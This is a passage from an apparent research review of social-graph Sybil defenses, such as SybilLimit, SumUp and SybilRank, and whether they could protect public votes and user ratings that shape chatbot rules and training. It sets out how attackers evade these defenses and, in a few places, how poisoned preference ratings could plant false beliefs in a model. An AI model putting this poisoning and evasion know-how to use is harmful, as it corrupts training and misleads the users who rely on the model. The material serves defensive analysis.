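Even 9% is enough to change many results. Suppose all 10,000 real people vote on whether a chatbot should volunteer its opinion on political questions, and reject the idea by 5,500 to 4,500. An operator with 101 attack edges could add 1,010 votes in favor and win by 5,510 to 5,500. If the real vote had been 8,000 to 2,000, the operator would have needed 601 attack edges. A developer that could roughly estimate the number of attack edges could therefore use the formula to decide how large a margin to require before acting on a vote.

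The proofs compare Sybils with all honest accounts, including the many that don't vote. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 honest people voted and all 1,000 Sybils did, the Sybils would cast half the votes with 100 attack edges. Some later methods therefore limit the number of votes that can cross an attack edge instead of the number of accounts behind it.

Small communities gain much less from these defenses. When Yu and colleagues ran SybilLimit on groups of 100 people taken from larger networks, it still admitted 10 to 20 Sybils per attack edge, so five to ten attack edges could let in as many Sybils as there were honest members. At the same rate, two or three attack edges would be enough in a community of 30 voters. SybilLimit's great advantage over SybilGuard in large networks also almost disappears in a 100-person network, where SybilGuard's routes were only 24 steps long.

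### What the proofs take for granted

These theorems assume, but do not ensure, that attack edges are scarce. SybilGuard argues that it is difficult to form close relationships with many real people, which is a claim about human behavior in the early 2000s. Its simulation with 2,500 attack edges had about 100 attackers, each of whom would have had to win the trust of about 25 people.

Some systems also restrict how quickly links can form. In cryptocurrencies that use the Duniter software, existing members certify newcomers. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) describes rules on how many certifications members give and receive and how far apart they may be in the network. It also describes time limits intended to slow a Sybil attack. Time limits could help a consultation that closes after a few weeks, but an attacker who expected the consultation could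 start forming links a year earlier.

An attacker can also take over a real person's account, which turns all of that person's friendships into attack edges. If the person has 20 friends and the defense admits 10 Sybils per edge, one stolen password could let in 200 Sybils. SybilGuard asks honest users to limit their number of links, to 30 for example, partly to contain this damage. A network of hacked computers adds attack edges only through the machines whose owners already belong to the system.

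The location of the attack edges also matters. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* reports a finding by Schoenebeck and colleagues that attacks at the periphery of the network defeat conductance-based methods. Real people there may belong to small groups with few outside links, so a Sybil group attached nearby has much the same link structure as its neighbors.

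Finally, a graph contains no information about how people vote, so someone with a single account who accepts $20 to support a vaping company's preferred rule would pass all of these tests.

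## Can a social graph limit fake votes instead of fake accounts?

To protect a vote, it would be enough for the organizer to limit how far one operator can shift the result, even if some Sybils remain. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, divide the field into Sybil detection, which tries to identify fake accounts, and Sybil tolerance, which limits the harm they can do.

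### Votes that travel through the graph

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, a tolerant system for websites that rank articles or videos by votes. The site chooses a trusted account as the collector. Each vote must travel to the collector along the links of the social graph, and each link has a capacity, the number of votes it can carry. A vote counts only if there is a route to the collector with capacity left on every link.

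The maximum flow is the largest number of votes that can reach the collector. It can't exceed the total capacity of any set of links that separates the voters from the collector. The attack edges separate the Sybils from the collector, so if each link can carry one vote, an operator with *g* attack edges gets at most *g* votes counted, however many accounts they run.

This simple version would also discard most honest votes, because a collector with ten friends could receive only ten votes. SumUp therefore adds capacity near the collector. The collector divides tickets among its links, and each account that receives tickets keeps one and passes the rest outward, as in Gatekeeper. A link's capacity is the number of tickets that passed along it, plus one unless it is one of the collector's own links. Where the tickets have run out, each link can carry only one vote.

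The number of tickets should roughly match the number of honest voters, which nobody knows in advance. SumUp starts with 100 tickets and keeps doubling the number while the votes it collects exceed half the tickets.

### Fifty Sybils behind two attack edges

Suppose a small community is voting on a rule for its model, with its founder, Olga, as the collector. Olga is linked to Ana and Ben. Ana is also linked to Carla, Dev and Ema, and Ben to Farid, Grace and Hana. Ema and Hana have each accepted one link from an operator who runs 50 Sybils, all linked to one another. Olga, Ana and Ben don't vote. The other six real people support the rule and the Sybils oppose it, so an ordinary count rejects it by 50 to 6.

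If every link carried one vote, Olga would receive only two, and both could be fake. With eight tickets, she receives eight:

| Links | Tickets on each | Capacity of each | Votes carried |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Olga to Ana and Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 on each |
| Ana and Ben to their six other friends | 1 | 2 | 2 from Ema and Hana, 1 from each of the others |
| Ema and Hana to the Sybils | 0 | 1 | 1 on each |

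All six real votes arrive, along with two fake ones, and the rule passes by 6 to 2. Another thousand Sybils would make no difference. But if the six real people had split four to two in favor, the two fake votes would have produced a tie.

The outcome depends heavily on the number of tickets. With 100, SumUp's usual starting point, tickets would flow past Ema and Hana into the Sybil region. Each attack edge could then carry at least 16 votes, and the rule would lose. A community this small would have to set the number by hand.

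### How strong the bound is

Tran and colleagues prove their bound for expanders, which are graphs without narrow cuts. With *C* tickets, *n* accounts and attack edges in random places,

$$\text{expected capacity per attack edge} = 1 + O\left(\frac{C}{n}\log C\right)$$

where *O* stands for at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. If few of the accounts vote, *C* is small compared with *n*, and each attack edge carries about one fake vote. If nearly everyone votes, the bound loosens to the order of log *n*.

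This is an average, and an attack edge close to the collector can carry far more. The chance that any attack edge lies among the accounts that receive tickets is less than *gC*/*n*. With 100 attack edges (*g*), 1,000 tickets (*C*) and a million accounts (*n*), the chance is below 10%. With 10,000 accounts, the bound is 1,000%, so it no longer limits the chance at all.

SumUp also loses some honest votes. If every account has *d* links, the proof gives the expected share that it can collect as

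$$\frac{d-\lambda_2}{d}\left(1-\frac{C}{n}\right)$$

Here λ<sub>2</sub> is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of who is linked to whom, and it is small in a well-connected graph. For a large random network where everyone has 20 friends, λ<sub>2</sub> is about 8.7, so the formula guarantees only 56% of the votes even when turnout is low.

SumUp did much better in simulations. Tran and colleagues added 100 attack edges to each of three networks, two from YouTube and Flickr and one artificial. SumUp collected over 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted, and over 80% when a tenth of users voted. About one fake vote per attack edge got through. On the YouTube network, SybilLimit would have accepted about 30 Sybils per attack edge, and each could have cast a vote.

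Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove (2013) point out in *Iolaus* that these rules are unfair, because a real person with ten friends still has one vote, while an operator with ten attack edges can attach each to a different Sybil and cast ten votes. Their system weights each rating, again using maximum flow, so that an operator's total weight stays bounded. It also ranks each rating against the same person's other ratings. This weakens bought votes, because someone who has rated little else provides little to rank against.

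### Penalizing the links that carried bad votes

SumUp's bound applies to each item separately, so an operator with 100 attack edges could cast about 100 fake votes on every article on a site. The collector can reduce this over time by marking votes as malicious. SumUp then adds a penalty to every link on a marked vote's route, because the operator could evade a penalty on the last link alone by replacing that Sybil with another.

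The penalty is 1 divided by the link's capacity, so an occasional bad vote adds less penalty to busy links near the collector. When an account next hands out tickets, each point of penalty cuts a link's weight to a fifth. SumUp removes a link whose penalty exceeds five, then slowly restores removed links in case it has cut off honest people.

Tran and colleagues tested a very unlucky case in which one of the collector's four links was an attack edge. In the first vote, the attacker cast 800 fake votes against 400 real ones. After one round of feedback, the attacker could cast only 97. After 12 rounds, SumUp had removed 90% of the attack edges and was still collecting more than 80% of honest votes.

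The collector in this test knew which votes were malicious. Tran and colleagues recommend that a collector acting for everyone give only objective feedback, such as penalizing votes for a corrupted file. An organizer collecting preferences has no objective standard for judging votes, and couldn't safely penalize people for disagreeing with the majority. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) proves that when most of the feedback on some subject is hostile, no way of combining it can recover the truth without outside audits. If an audit established that an account was fake, the collector could penalize its route without judging the account's opinions.

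### Suspicious votes on Digg

Tran and colleagues also ran SumUp on past votes from Digg, a site that put popular articles on a front page with several million views a day. They used the account of Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector. SumUp should have collected about 90% of the votes on an ordinary article, but it collected less than half of the votes on about 800 of the 137,480 popular articles.

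Nobody had a list of Digg's actual Sybils, so the researchers inspected a random 30 of these articles by hand. Half showed signs of an attack, most often a large share of votes from accounts created on the day the article appeared. The researchers also inspected 30 of the 41 articles for which SumUp collected less than a fifth of the votes, and 20 looked suspicious. Articles with a low share also tended to receive more negative votes after reaching the front page, which is some independent evidence that they didn't deserve to be there.

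However, most of the missing votes came from accounts outside the main connected part of the network. Attackers had no reason to build links, because Digg wasn't using SumUp, and people who never made friends on the site would have lost their votes too. The Digg results show that SumUp can expose crude vote-buying or Sybil campaigns, but they barely test its bound on attack edges.

### Removing the incentive to use a second account

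SumUp leaves an operator with some extra votes. A stricter goal is false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by using more than one account. Without outside information about the voters, this goal is nearly hopeless, because even the best false-name-proof rule for two options decides by coin flip whenever voters disagree.

A social graph does not easily limit fake votes. Suppose the collector knows Ana and Ben, and a third account has links to both. That account may belong to a real person, but Ana could also have created it and moved her link with Ben to it. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues show that to ensure no one ever gains from such tricks, the collector must give the third account's vote no weight. Nearly everyone in a real network would lose their vote for the same reason, because most people are connected to the collector by several routes.

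*False-Name-Proofness in Social Networks* (Conitzer, Immorlica and colleagues, 2010) avoids this result by assuming that Ben would refuse a link to an account he didn't recognize. Fake accounts can then link only to one another and to their makers' real accounts. In the method, which *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) explains, the organizer starts with some trusted accounts and chooses *k*, the largest number of people who might plausibly conspire. The organizer then excludes every account that would be cut off from all the trusted ones if *k* or fewer other accounts were removed. Any fake accounts made by *k* conspirators fail this test, because removing the conspirators' real accounts cuts the fake ones off.

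The organizer then repeats the test on the remaining accounts until no more are excluded. After a single pass, people would still have a reason to cheat, because fake accounts that couldn't vote might still provide the extra routes that kept a friend's account in. If no accounts are trusted at the start, the organizer can verify some, using an efficient algorithm to find the smallest set that needs checking.

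Under these assumptions the guarantee is complete, whereas SumUp only limits the damage. But many real people lose their votes. Anyone without a direct link to a trusted account needs at least *k* + 1 routes to the trusted accounts that share nobody along the way, and therefore at least *k* + 1 friends. In the YouTube network that Tran and colleagues used, half the accounts had two links or fewer, so setting *k* = 2 would exclude nearly all of those. Conitzer and Yokoo consider it reasonable to exclude a few poorly connected people, but in this network the rule would exclude close to half the electorate.

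Olga's community would do even worse. With *k* = 2, the test removes all 50 Sybils, but also all six people who voted, leaving only Ana and Ben. With *k* = 1, it excludes Carla, Dev, Farid and Grace, because each depends on one friend, and keeps the Sybils, because they have separate routes through Ema and Hana. An organizer choosing *k* would have to count Ema and Hana as conspirators, even though they were only deceived.

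### Capping feedback on a chatbot

A developer using SumUp would first need a collector. In a community that writes its own rules, this could be a founder or several members whom the others have met. A chatbot company could use several people it knows from different communities, for the same reason it would choose trusted seeds from different communities. SumUp also lets each user act as their own collector and see a personal ranking, but this doesn't help when everyone shares one model.

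The developer must also decide what counts as one item. A proposed rule is clearly one item, but chatbot users write their own prompts, so almost every answer they rate is a new item with a single voter. SumUp in its original form would therefore let an operator with one attack edge rate thousands of answers by casting one vote on each.

A better design would treat a whole round of training as one item and let every rating use up capacity until the next round. Suppose each account may submit 20 ratings. Without a graph, 50 Sybils could submit 1,000. If each link far from the collector could carry only 20 ratings per round, two attack edges would let through at most 40, no matter how many accounts the operator ran or how many ratings each one submitted. The limit would also restrict real people, because those who depend on the same link would have to share its 20 ratings.

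The operator could still use all 40 votes on one subject, so a vote cap protects a model less well than it protects a ranking. In a ranking, 40 fake votes against 10,000 real ones hardly matter. But in the training test by Hillel and colleagues, 100 poisoned ratings were enough to plant a false headline. An operator with 100 attack edges could submit that many if each edge let through one rating. The cap limits how many fake ratings get in, but they can still all push the model the same way on a subject that few others rate.

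Theory does not establish how many poisoned comparisons an attack needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds comparisons may need many of them, and another paper in which flipping a small, carefully chosen subset was enough. Sybils add comparisons, so the proof is mildly reassuring. But a chatbot user can create new comparisons by typing a prompt, which *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes an attacker who flips labels can't do. A developer could add a second cap for each subject, but would have to guess in advance which subjects an attacker might choose.

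### The nearest existing systems

No published work appears to have applied a graph-based vote cap to the feedback that trains a language model. The closest system in use is Solidago, which Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues describe in *Solidago* (2022, revised 2024). It has run since September 2023 on Tournesol, a website where people compare YouTube videos and say which should be recommended more widely. By the 2024 revision, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons.

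Tournesol trusts people who verify an email address from an organization that controls who gets one, such as the World Health Organization. *Tournesol* (2021) announced a plan to also let users vouch for others, which Solidago implements. Trust spreads through these vouches, shrinking at each step, and no account can hold more than one unit of trust. With Tournesol's settings, all of a person's vouches together can add at most four times that person's own trust to the system, even if they vouch for a thousand fake accounts.

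People with low or zero trust scores can still vote. For each video, Solidago limits the extra voting rights it gives them to two units plus 10% of the total trust of everyone who compared that video. The limit is 12 units when total trust is 100, but 2.3 units when it is only three, which is much larger relative to trust, so little-known videos are more exposed to fake votes. Solidago also limits how far each unit of voting rights can move a video's score. A language model has no such limit, because training on one answer can change many others.

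Developers have also begun to use flow limits for AI agents that buy services from one another. *AgentValve* routes each payment through a trust network and permanently uses up capacity when the buyer reports a bad result, so the cap limits the total an attacker can take over time. The harm here is lost money, which can't exceed the amount that gets through. Fake ratings have no fixed dollar value, so a developer would have to measure their harm by training models on them.

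*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 66 million past payments to rate companies that sell services to AI agents. Under its strictest scoring rule, no seller's score can exceed what the buyer has already spent with sellers it knows. Many sellers can tie at that ceiling, which makes it harder to choose between them. For 23.6% of buyers, a looser scoring rule gave the top rank to the seller they went on to use, compared with 3.7% for a simple popularity count. Manipulating the looser rule cost an attacker about 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent. A developer capping votes on a model's rules would face a similar tradeoff, since a cap tight enough to block most fake votes can also hide how much more support one rule has than another.

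## Do real social networks meet the conditions of the guarantees?

The guarantees of social-graph defenses hold only if the participants have a graph that records real trust, the honest region of that graph mixes fast, attack edges are scarce, and the defense starts from honest seeds. Researchers have tested the last three conditions with data from sites such as Facebook and LiveJournal, and the results are worse than the designers of the early defenses expected. The first condition may be a more basic obstacle for an AI developer, which usually has no graph.

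### How fast social networks mix

When Yu and colleagues published SybilLimit in 2008, nobody had confirmed that real social networks mix fast. There was reason to doubt it, because people form groups with many links inside and few between them, and a random walk can get stuck in one. But SybilLimit worked well with short walks on three large networks: 10 steps on Friendster and LiveJournal, and 15 on DBLP, which links researchers who have written papers together. Yu and colleagues took this as the first evidence that real networks mix fast, although they had not measured how close to random the walks' endpoints were.

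Mohaisen, Yun and Kim (2010), in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, did measure it, on 15 graphs with up to about 1.1 million accounts. They expressed the remaining distance from randomness as a number ε. If ε is 0.1, the chance that a walk ends in any given group of accounts is within 10 percentage points of what it would be after an endless walk. The number of steps *T* needed to get this close is at least

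$$T(\varepsilon) \ge \frac{\mu}{2(1-\mu)} \ln\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$$

Here μ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of probabilities that a random walk steps from one account to another. The closer μ is to 1, the slower the graph mixes. For DBLP, μ was about 0.9975, so a walk needs at least 320 steps to bring ε down to 0.1. LiveJournal needed about 1,500 to 2,500 steps.

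These figures describe the worst starting point in each network, and most accounts do better. But in all except a few online networks, most accounts needed longer walks than the 10 or 15 steps used in SybilLimit's tests. Mohaisen and colleagues suggest that SybilLimit worked anyway because it can tolerate a larger ε than its proof assumes, and because its designers had removed the people with the fewest links.

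A developer could use longer walks, but they would give less protection. In a network of 10,000 people, lengthening the walks from 10 steps to 100 would raise the number of Sybils let in per attack edge from about 10 to about 100. SybilLimit would also tolerate fewer than 100 attack edges, rather than fewer than 1,000.

Networks based on real acquaintance, such as those of co-authors, tended to mix more slowly than online networks where a link means little. LiveJournal, an online network that mixed very slowly, was an exception. If the pattern holds generally, the conditions tend to conflict, because links that are hard for an attacker to obtain tend to form slow-mixing graphs. Mohaisen, Hopper and Kim, in *Keep your friends close*, criticize existing defenses for ignoring differences in trust between networks and between one person's links.

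### Removing people with few links

SybilLimit's designers removed every account with fewer than five links before they ran their tests. Each removal can leave other accounts with fewer than five, so the process repeats until every remaining account has at least five. *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, applied this pruning to nine networks, and in six of them it removed more than 70% of the accounts. The table shows five of the nine networks. Higher conductance means faster mixing.

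| Network | Accounts before | Accounts after | Share removed | Estimated conductance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Wiki-Talk (Wikipedia editors) | 92,117 | 13,069 | 86% | rose from 0.047 to 0.333 |
| Epinions (product reviewers) | 26,588 | 5,624 | 79% | rose from 0.020 to 0.040 |
| DBLP (co-authors) | 718,115 | 191,172 | 73% | rose from 0.016 to 0.020 |
| Enron (email contacts) | 33,696 | 9,357 | 72% | stayed at 0.005 |
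| Facebook (New Orleans) | 63,392 | 40,757 | 36% | rose from 0.020 to 0.023 |

Pruning made Wiki-Talk mix much faster, but it removed six in seven people. On the Enron network, pruning made SybilLimit less accurate, because removing so many people broke up the connections among the rest.

In a public vote, the people removed would lose their say even though nothing suggests they are fake. Many would probably be newcomers and occasional users, whose opinions a chatbot company presumably wants too. The rule would barely hinder an attacker, since a Sybil can get five links from other Sybils.

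In *Improving Social Network-based Sybil Defenses by Rewiring and Augmenting Social Graphs*, Mohaisen and Hollenbeck found that fast-mixing graphs tend to have one large core. They proposed changing the links of slow-mixing graphs. This could keep more people in the graph, but a link added by software does not show that the people it connects trust each other.

### Communities that look like Sybil regions

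*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) shows why close-knit groups cause so much trouble. The paper compares SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and SybilInfer, which estimates the probability that each account is honest. All four in effect rank accounts by how well they are connected to the trusted seed. On an artificial network made of two communities of 256 accounts, the four rankings had largely the same top 256 accounts, which were the members of the seed's community, but differed in their order within each community. The defenses were therefore finding the seed's community, which is the same as finding the honest accounts only if all honest people belong to it.

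To see what happens when a network doesn't meet the conditions, the researchers gradually rearranged the links among 512 honest accounts until only five connected one half to the other, keeping each account's number of links the same. At each stage, they attached 256 Sybils through 40 randomly placed attack edges. By the end, the defenses ranked accounts little better than chance. About 20 of the attack edges would have led to the seed's half of the network, so the Sybils were better connected to the seed than the honest accounts in the other half were.

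The same thing happened on eight real networks, where the correlation between the strength of a network's communities and the defenses' accuracy was −0.81. The simulated attacks were heavy, with one attack edge for every 20 honest links, but this doesn't explain the trend. The defenses did worse on the networks with the strongest communities, even though those networks had fewer attack edges per person than most of the others.

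A defense could discard a minority from a consultation. Suppose 100 members of a religious minority take part alongside 900 other people. Each of the 100 has ten links, and only 20 of the group's links lead outside it, so its conductance is 20/1,000, or 0.02. An operator running 100 Sybils with ten links each and 20 attack edges in total would produce a group with the same conductance. A defense that started from a seed among the 900 would have no basis for accepting one group and rejecting the other.

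Losing such a group could also change which rules pass. Under the Polis formula, which is designed to protect minorities, a statement with estimated support of 80% in the majority and 20% in the minority scores 0.16. If the defense removed the minority and left Polis with only one group, the statement would score 0.80, enough to enter the constitution in the US experiment. This could happen because social communities, though not the same as opinion groups, will sometimes overlap with them.

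Viswanath and colleagues suggest giving the defense a known honest or fake account in every community. That would solve the problem in the example if the organizers knew that the minority existed and could find a member to trust, but they are most likely to miss the groups they know least about.

### How many attack edges are too many

Alvisi and colleagues tested the condition on attack edges by simulating an attacker who sends honest people as many link requests as there are links among them. The requests went mainly to people with many friends, and the researchers varied the share that succeeded. On the pruned Facebook network of 40,757 people, SybilLimit worked very well when 1% of requests succeeded. This created roughly 6,300 attack edges, about as many as SybilLimit's theory allows. As the share rose towards 10%, the ranking quickly filled with Sybils.

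With enough attack edges, conductance no longer reveals an attack. On DBLP, it was nearly twice its original level when 10% of requests succeeded. Random attack edges widen every cut in the graph, including the narrow ones between honest communities. If the honest region has *m* edges and conductance φ, the number of attack edges needed to hide the attack is on the order of

$$\varphi\, m \ln\frac{1}{\varphi}$$

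For the full Facebook network, with 816,886 edges and a conductance of 0.020, this is about 64,000, ignoring constant factors. With a conductance of 0.010, it would be about 38,000. A network that mixes slowly is therefore also easier to attack undetected.

The location of the attack edges can matter as much as their number. Viswanath and colleagues let Sybils attach to the people closest to the seed in a Facebook network of 514 graduate students. The number of attack edges stayed the same, but the defenses' rankings got worse as the Sybils moved closer. The rankings fell to no better than chance, then began to place Sybils above real people.

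### Ranking accounts within one community

Since honest people form many communities, Alvisi and colleagues argue that a defense starting from one seed should list trustworthy accounts in that seed's community instead of trying to judge the whole network. The community is more likely to mix fast than the network as a whole.

They recommend Andersen, Chung and Lang's method for finding communities. A random walk starts at the seed. At each step it jumps back to the seed with a small probability α, and otherwise moves to a random neighbor. An account's score is the long-run share of time the walk spends at that account, divided by the account's number of links. Because the walk keeps returning to the seed, it spends most of its time nearby.

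The choice of community-finding method matters. Viswanath and colleagues found that another method, which repeatedly adds whichever neighboring account keeps the group's conductance lowest, did about as well as the specialized defenses. Alvisi and colleagues later showed that an attacker could defeat it with only two attack edges. They arranged the Sybils in a chain so that adding the next Sybil always kept conductance lowest, and the method accepted every Sybil before any of the seed's real friends.

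For the random-walk method, Alvisi and colleagues proved a guarantee. Take a community of honest people that mixes in τ steps and has few edges to the outside. If α is set to 1/(10τ), then from most seeds in the community, nearly all the members will score above a certain threshold, and few outsiders will. The proof works by limiting how much of the score leaks out. Averaged over possible seeds,

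$$\text{leaked share} \le 10\,\tau \times \text{conductance of the community}$$

Suppose 1,000 people have 20 links each, 20 links in total lead outside, and walks mix in ten steps. The conductance is 20/20,000, or 0.001, so at most 10% of the score leaks. The bound treats links to Sybils and links to honest people elsewhere the same way, so a community with many outside friends gets a weaker guarantee. Small communities also get weak guarantees. If 30 people had six links each and only two links in total led outside, up to a third of the score could leak, even if walks mixed in three steps.

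In simulations on Facebook, the method did about as well when 5% of the attacker's requests succeeded as SybilLimit did when 1% succeeded. It also did not require first pruning people with few links. This makes it a better choice than SybilLimit for most consultations, but it can verify only one community at a time. A developer consulting 50 communities would need a seed in each and some way of combining 50 rankings.

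### Badly placed seeds and patient attackers

The condition that seeds be honest is probably the easiest for a developer to meet, because its staff could check a few dozen people in person. However, the theorem covers only most seeds in a community, and the exceptions include honest people close to the attack edges, whose walks often end among Sybils. When a defense combines rankings from several seeds, one such seed could concentrate its trust on a few Sybils and lift them to the top of the combined ranking. Alvisi and colleagues knew of no proof that rules this out, although they were encouraged by the results of SybilRank, which uses several seeds.

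An attacker can also make a good seed worse over time. All the guarantees described so far treat the graph as fixed. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses*, studied an attacker who never has more attack edges than the defense allows but can replace some with new ones. In their simulation, SybilInfer classified 1,000 honest accounts and 1,000 Sybils, with 100 attack edges between them. After each round, the attacker kept the links of the Sybils that had escaped detection and replaced the rest with links closer to the seed. SybilInfer made more errors as the rounds went on, even though half of the honest people never accepted a link from a Sybil. The attacker doesn't need to know who the seed is beforehand, because they can infer it from which Sybils escape detection.

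SybilLimit failed more completely. It caps how many accounts each sampled edge can admit, but the cap rises as the verifier accepts more accounts, because the number of honest people isn't known in advance. The attacker got Sybils accepted, then replaced them with new ones. Each replacement counted as another acceptance and raised the cap. On a Facebook network of 46,952 people, ten malicious accounts with 80 attack edges could increase the number of accepted Sybils every round, with no upper bound.

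Liu and colleagues also describe how an attacker could turn SumUp's penalties against honest people. SumUp penalizes even honest links along a fake vote's route, so an attacker who repeatedly sent fake votes through the same person could eventually get that person's links removed and silence a real voter.

Several of these attacks have partial remedies. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing several seeds at random and changing them regularly, and penalizing links near the voter more heavily than those near the collector. Their proposals for SybilLimit, such as processing new registrations in batches, would slow the attack without stopping it. The organizer of a single vote can more simply record the graph once, before announcing the vote, and accept no new accounts afterwards. Feedback on a chatbot arrives every day, so its developer would have to keep updating the graph and would remain exposed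 to these attacks.

### Where would the graph come from?

ChatGPT's rating buttons, Arena's votes and the consultations run for Anthropic and OpenAI collect opinions but don't record who knows whom. Someone would have to build or import a social graph before any of them could use a defense based on one.

Zhong and Sastry (2017), in *Systems Applications of Social Networks*, distinguish between links that people declare, such as Facebook friendships, and links that software infers from behavior, such as emails or instant messages. Keeping only the links between people who interact regularly, as Yu suggests, leaves a much sparser graph, so a rule that excludes people with few links would probably exclude more people. According to Liu and colleagues, such links come and go more often, which gives an attacker more changes to hide among.

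Asking participants to name the people they trust works only if the participants know one another. Suppose a developer picks 1,000 people at random from a country of 250 million adults, and each has 200 friends. The expected number of friendships among the 1,000 is 0.4, so most likely no two of them would be friends and there would be no graph to analyze. This makes it nearly impossible to both choose participants at random and check them through their friendships with one another. A group that already knows its members, such as the Second Life Project, could build a graph by vouching, but small groups get the weakest guarantees.

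The alternative is to import a graph that covers far more people than the consultation does. Zhong and Sastry describe how Pinterest and the music site Last.fm let users copy their friends from Facebook, and how the most active users later relied more on links they had made on the new site. They also warn that a social network's terms of service may forbid others to store its data or use it offline, so a developer might need the network's cooperation.

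Even with permission, an imported graph leaves people out. If 70% of participants connected a Facebook account, and pruning removed 36% of those, as it did in the New Orleans network, only 45% of participants would still have a vote. People who avoid social media, perhaps because they distrust technology companies, might hold different views on AI from those who remain.

Using a social graph also reduces privacy, because each link identifies two people, one of whom may never have agreed to take part. A developer that stored the graph with the votes would have a record of people's political or moral opinions and who their friends are. A list of who knows whom might harm Second Life Project members on parole more than a few fake votes would.

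A social network could reduce this risk by running the calculation itself and sending the developer only a score for each participant. The developer would never see the friendships, but it also could not check the scores, so it would have to trust the network to decide whose opinions count.

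## How did social-graph defenses fare against real fake accounts?

Most tests of social-graph defenses attach invented Sybils to a copy of a real network, so the researchers decide how the Sybils behave. Researchers have also studied Sybils made by real attackers on two social networks, Tuenti in Spain and Renren in China. On Tuenti, many of these Sybils formed clusters with few attack edges, which fits the theory, but on Renren most had no links to other Sybils.

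### Clusters on Tuenti

Tuenti was the largest social network in Spain, with about 11 million accounts, and people could join only by invitation. Its 14 reviewers checked accounts that users had reported, but only about 5% of these were fake. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank, which ranks accounts by the trust that reaches them from known honest accounts (seeds), on a snapshot of the network from August 2011. They found 595 communities, inspected four accounts in each, and used the accounts that passed inspection as seeds. They also set aside very new accounts, which have few friends whether they are real or fake.

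The researchers inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were fake. They then checked 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000 and estimated that about 90% of the lowest-ranked 200,000 were fake. Above that point, the share fell abruptly to about 50%, then to about 10%. Reviewing the lowest-ranked 200,000 accounts would take about 570 hours, while finding as many fakes through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

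SybilRank therefore saved reviewers a lot of time, and people are fairly good at the checking that remains. In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues showed real and fake profiles from Renren and Facebook to experts, students and paid online workers. The experts and students caught nearly all the fakes, the paid workers missed more, and all three groups rarely mistook a real person for a fake. But excluding Tuenti's 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts from a vote without checking them would have shut out about 20,000 real people.

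It is harder to say how many fakes SybilRank missed, because Tuenti kept its estimate of the total confidential, but Cao and colleagues found that fakes with many real friends could rank high. The fakes among the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were rarely isolated, and three large groups of them had a simple, treelike pattern of links, which suggests that someone created them automatically. Tuenti's invitation rule probably contributed to these connections, because every fake began with a link to the account that had invited it. An attacker who used each fake to invite the next would have built a cluster unintentionally.

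### Scattered Sybils on Renren

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) examined about 660,000 accounts that Renren, a social network with 120 million users and open registration, had banned as Sybils. Most of them existed to spread advertising. More than 70% had no link to another Sybil. They had befriended real people instead, often using a profile photo of an attractive young man or woman. In a sample of 1,000 Sybils and 1,000 normal users, people accepted 26% of the Sybils' friend requests and 79% of the normal users'.

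Even the Sybils that did link to one another did not resemble the Sybil region that the defenses look for. The largest connected group contained 63,541 Sybils, with 134,941 internal links and 9,848,881 attack edges. That is an average of about 155 attack edges per Sybil and 73 per internal link. The group's conductance was about 0.97, compared with 0.14 for "Finn", "Gita" and "Hugo" with their single attack edge.

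Most of the links between Sybils seem to have been accidental. Yang and colleagues looked at the order in which 1,000 Sybils in the largest group had made friends, and found the links to other Sybils scattered almost at random. An attacker who wanted Sybils to vouch for one another would presumably have linked them before approaching real people. Software for running fake accounts on Renren, one version of which cost $37, searched for popular users to befriend. Successful Sybils were popular, so other attackers' software sometimes picked them, and Sybils accepted almost every request.

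| | Tuenti | Renren |
|---|---|---|
| How people joined | by invitation | open to anyone |
| How the researchers found the Sybils | SybilRank, then inspection by staff | bans based mainly on spam and friend requests |
| Sybils studied | 2,000 inspected individually; about 180,000 estimated from samples | about 660,000 |
| Links between Sybils | common among the lowest-ranked accounts | absent for more than 70% |

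The two studies may disagree partly because of how they found their Sybils. SybilRank gives low ranks to accounts with few links to the honest region, so the bottom of its ranking was likely to include clusters. Scattered Sybils on Tuenti could have ranked among the real users. The researchers also sampled accounts from across the network, but confidentiality kept them from publishing how many were fake. Renren's newest detector had the opposite bias, because it flagged accounts whose friends did not know one another. But that detector supplied only about 100,000 of the 660,000 Sybils, so its bias can't explain the whole pattern.

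The Renren attackers also had no reason to hide from a graph-based defense, since the company wasn't using one. They gathered millions of attack edges because they wanted an audience. Someone posing as a crowd of voters would have a stronger reason to befriend real users if the organizer required it.

### Why the defenses failed on scattered Sybils

Alvisi and colleagues simulated the Renren pattern on their Facebook network by giving each isolated Sybil many attack edges. They then measured how often each of five methods ranked a random honest account above a random Sybil. A perfect method would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

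| Method | Chance of ranking the honest account higher |
|---|---:|
| Gatekeeper | 0.49 |
| SybilLimit | 0.45 |
| SybilGuard | 0.44 |
| Random walks that keep returning to the seed | 0.37 |
| Adding whichever neighbor keeps conductance lowest | 0.34 |

None of the defenses that Alvisi and colleagues tested did better than random guessing. The method with returning walks, which they recommend and which had performed best against their other attacks, was among the worst. They did not test SybilRank, but it also depends on attack edges being scarce.

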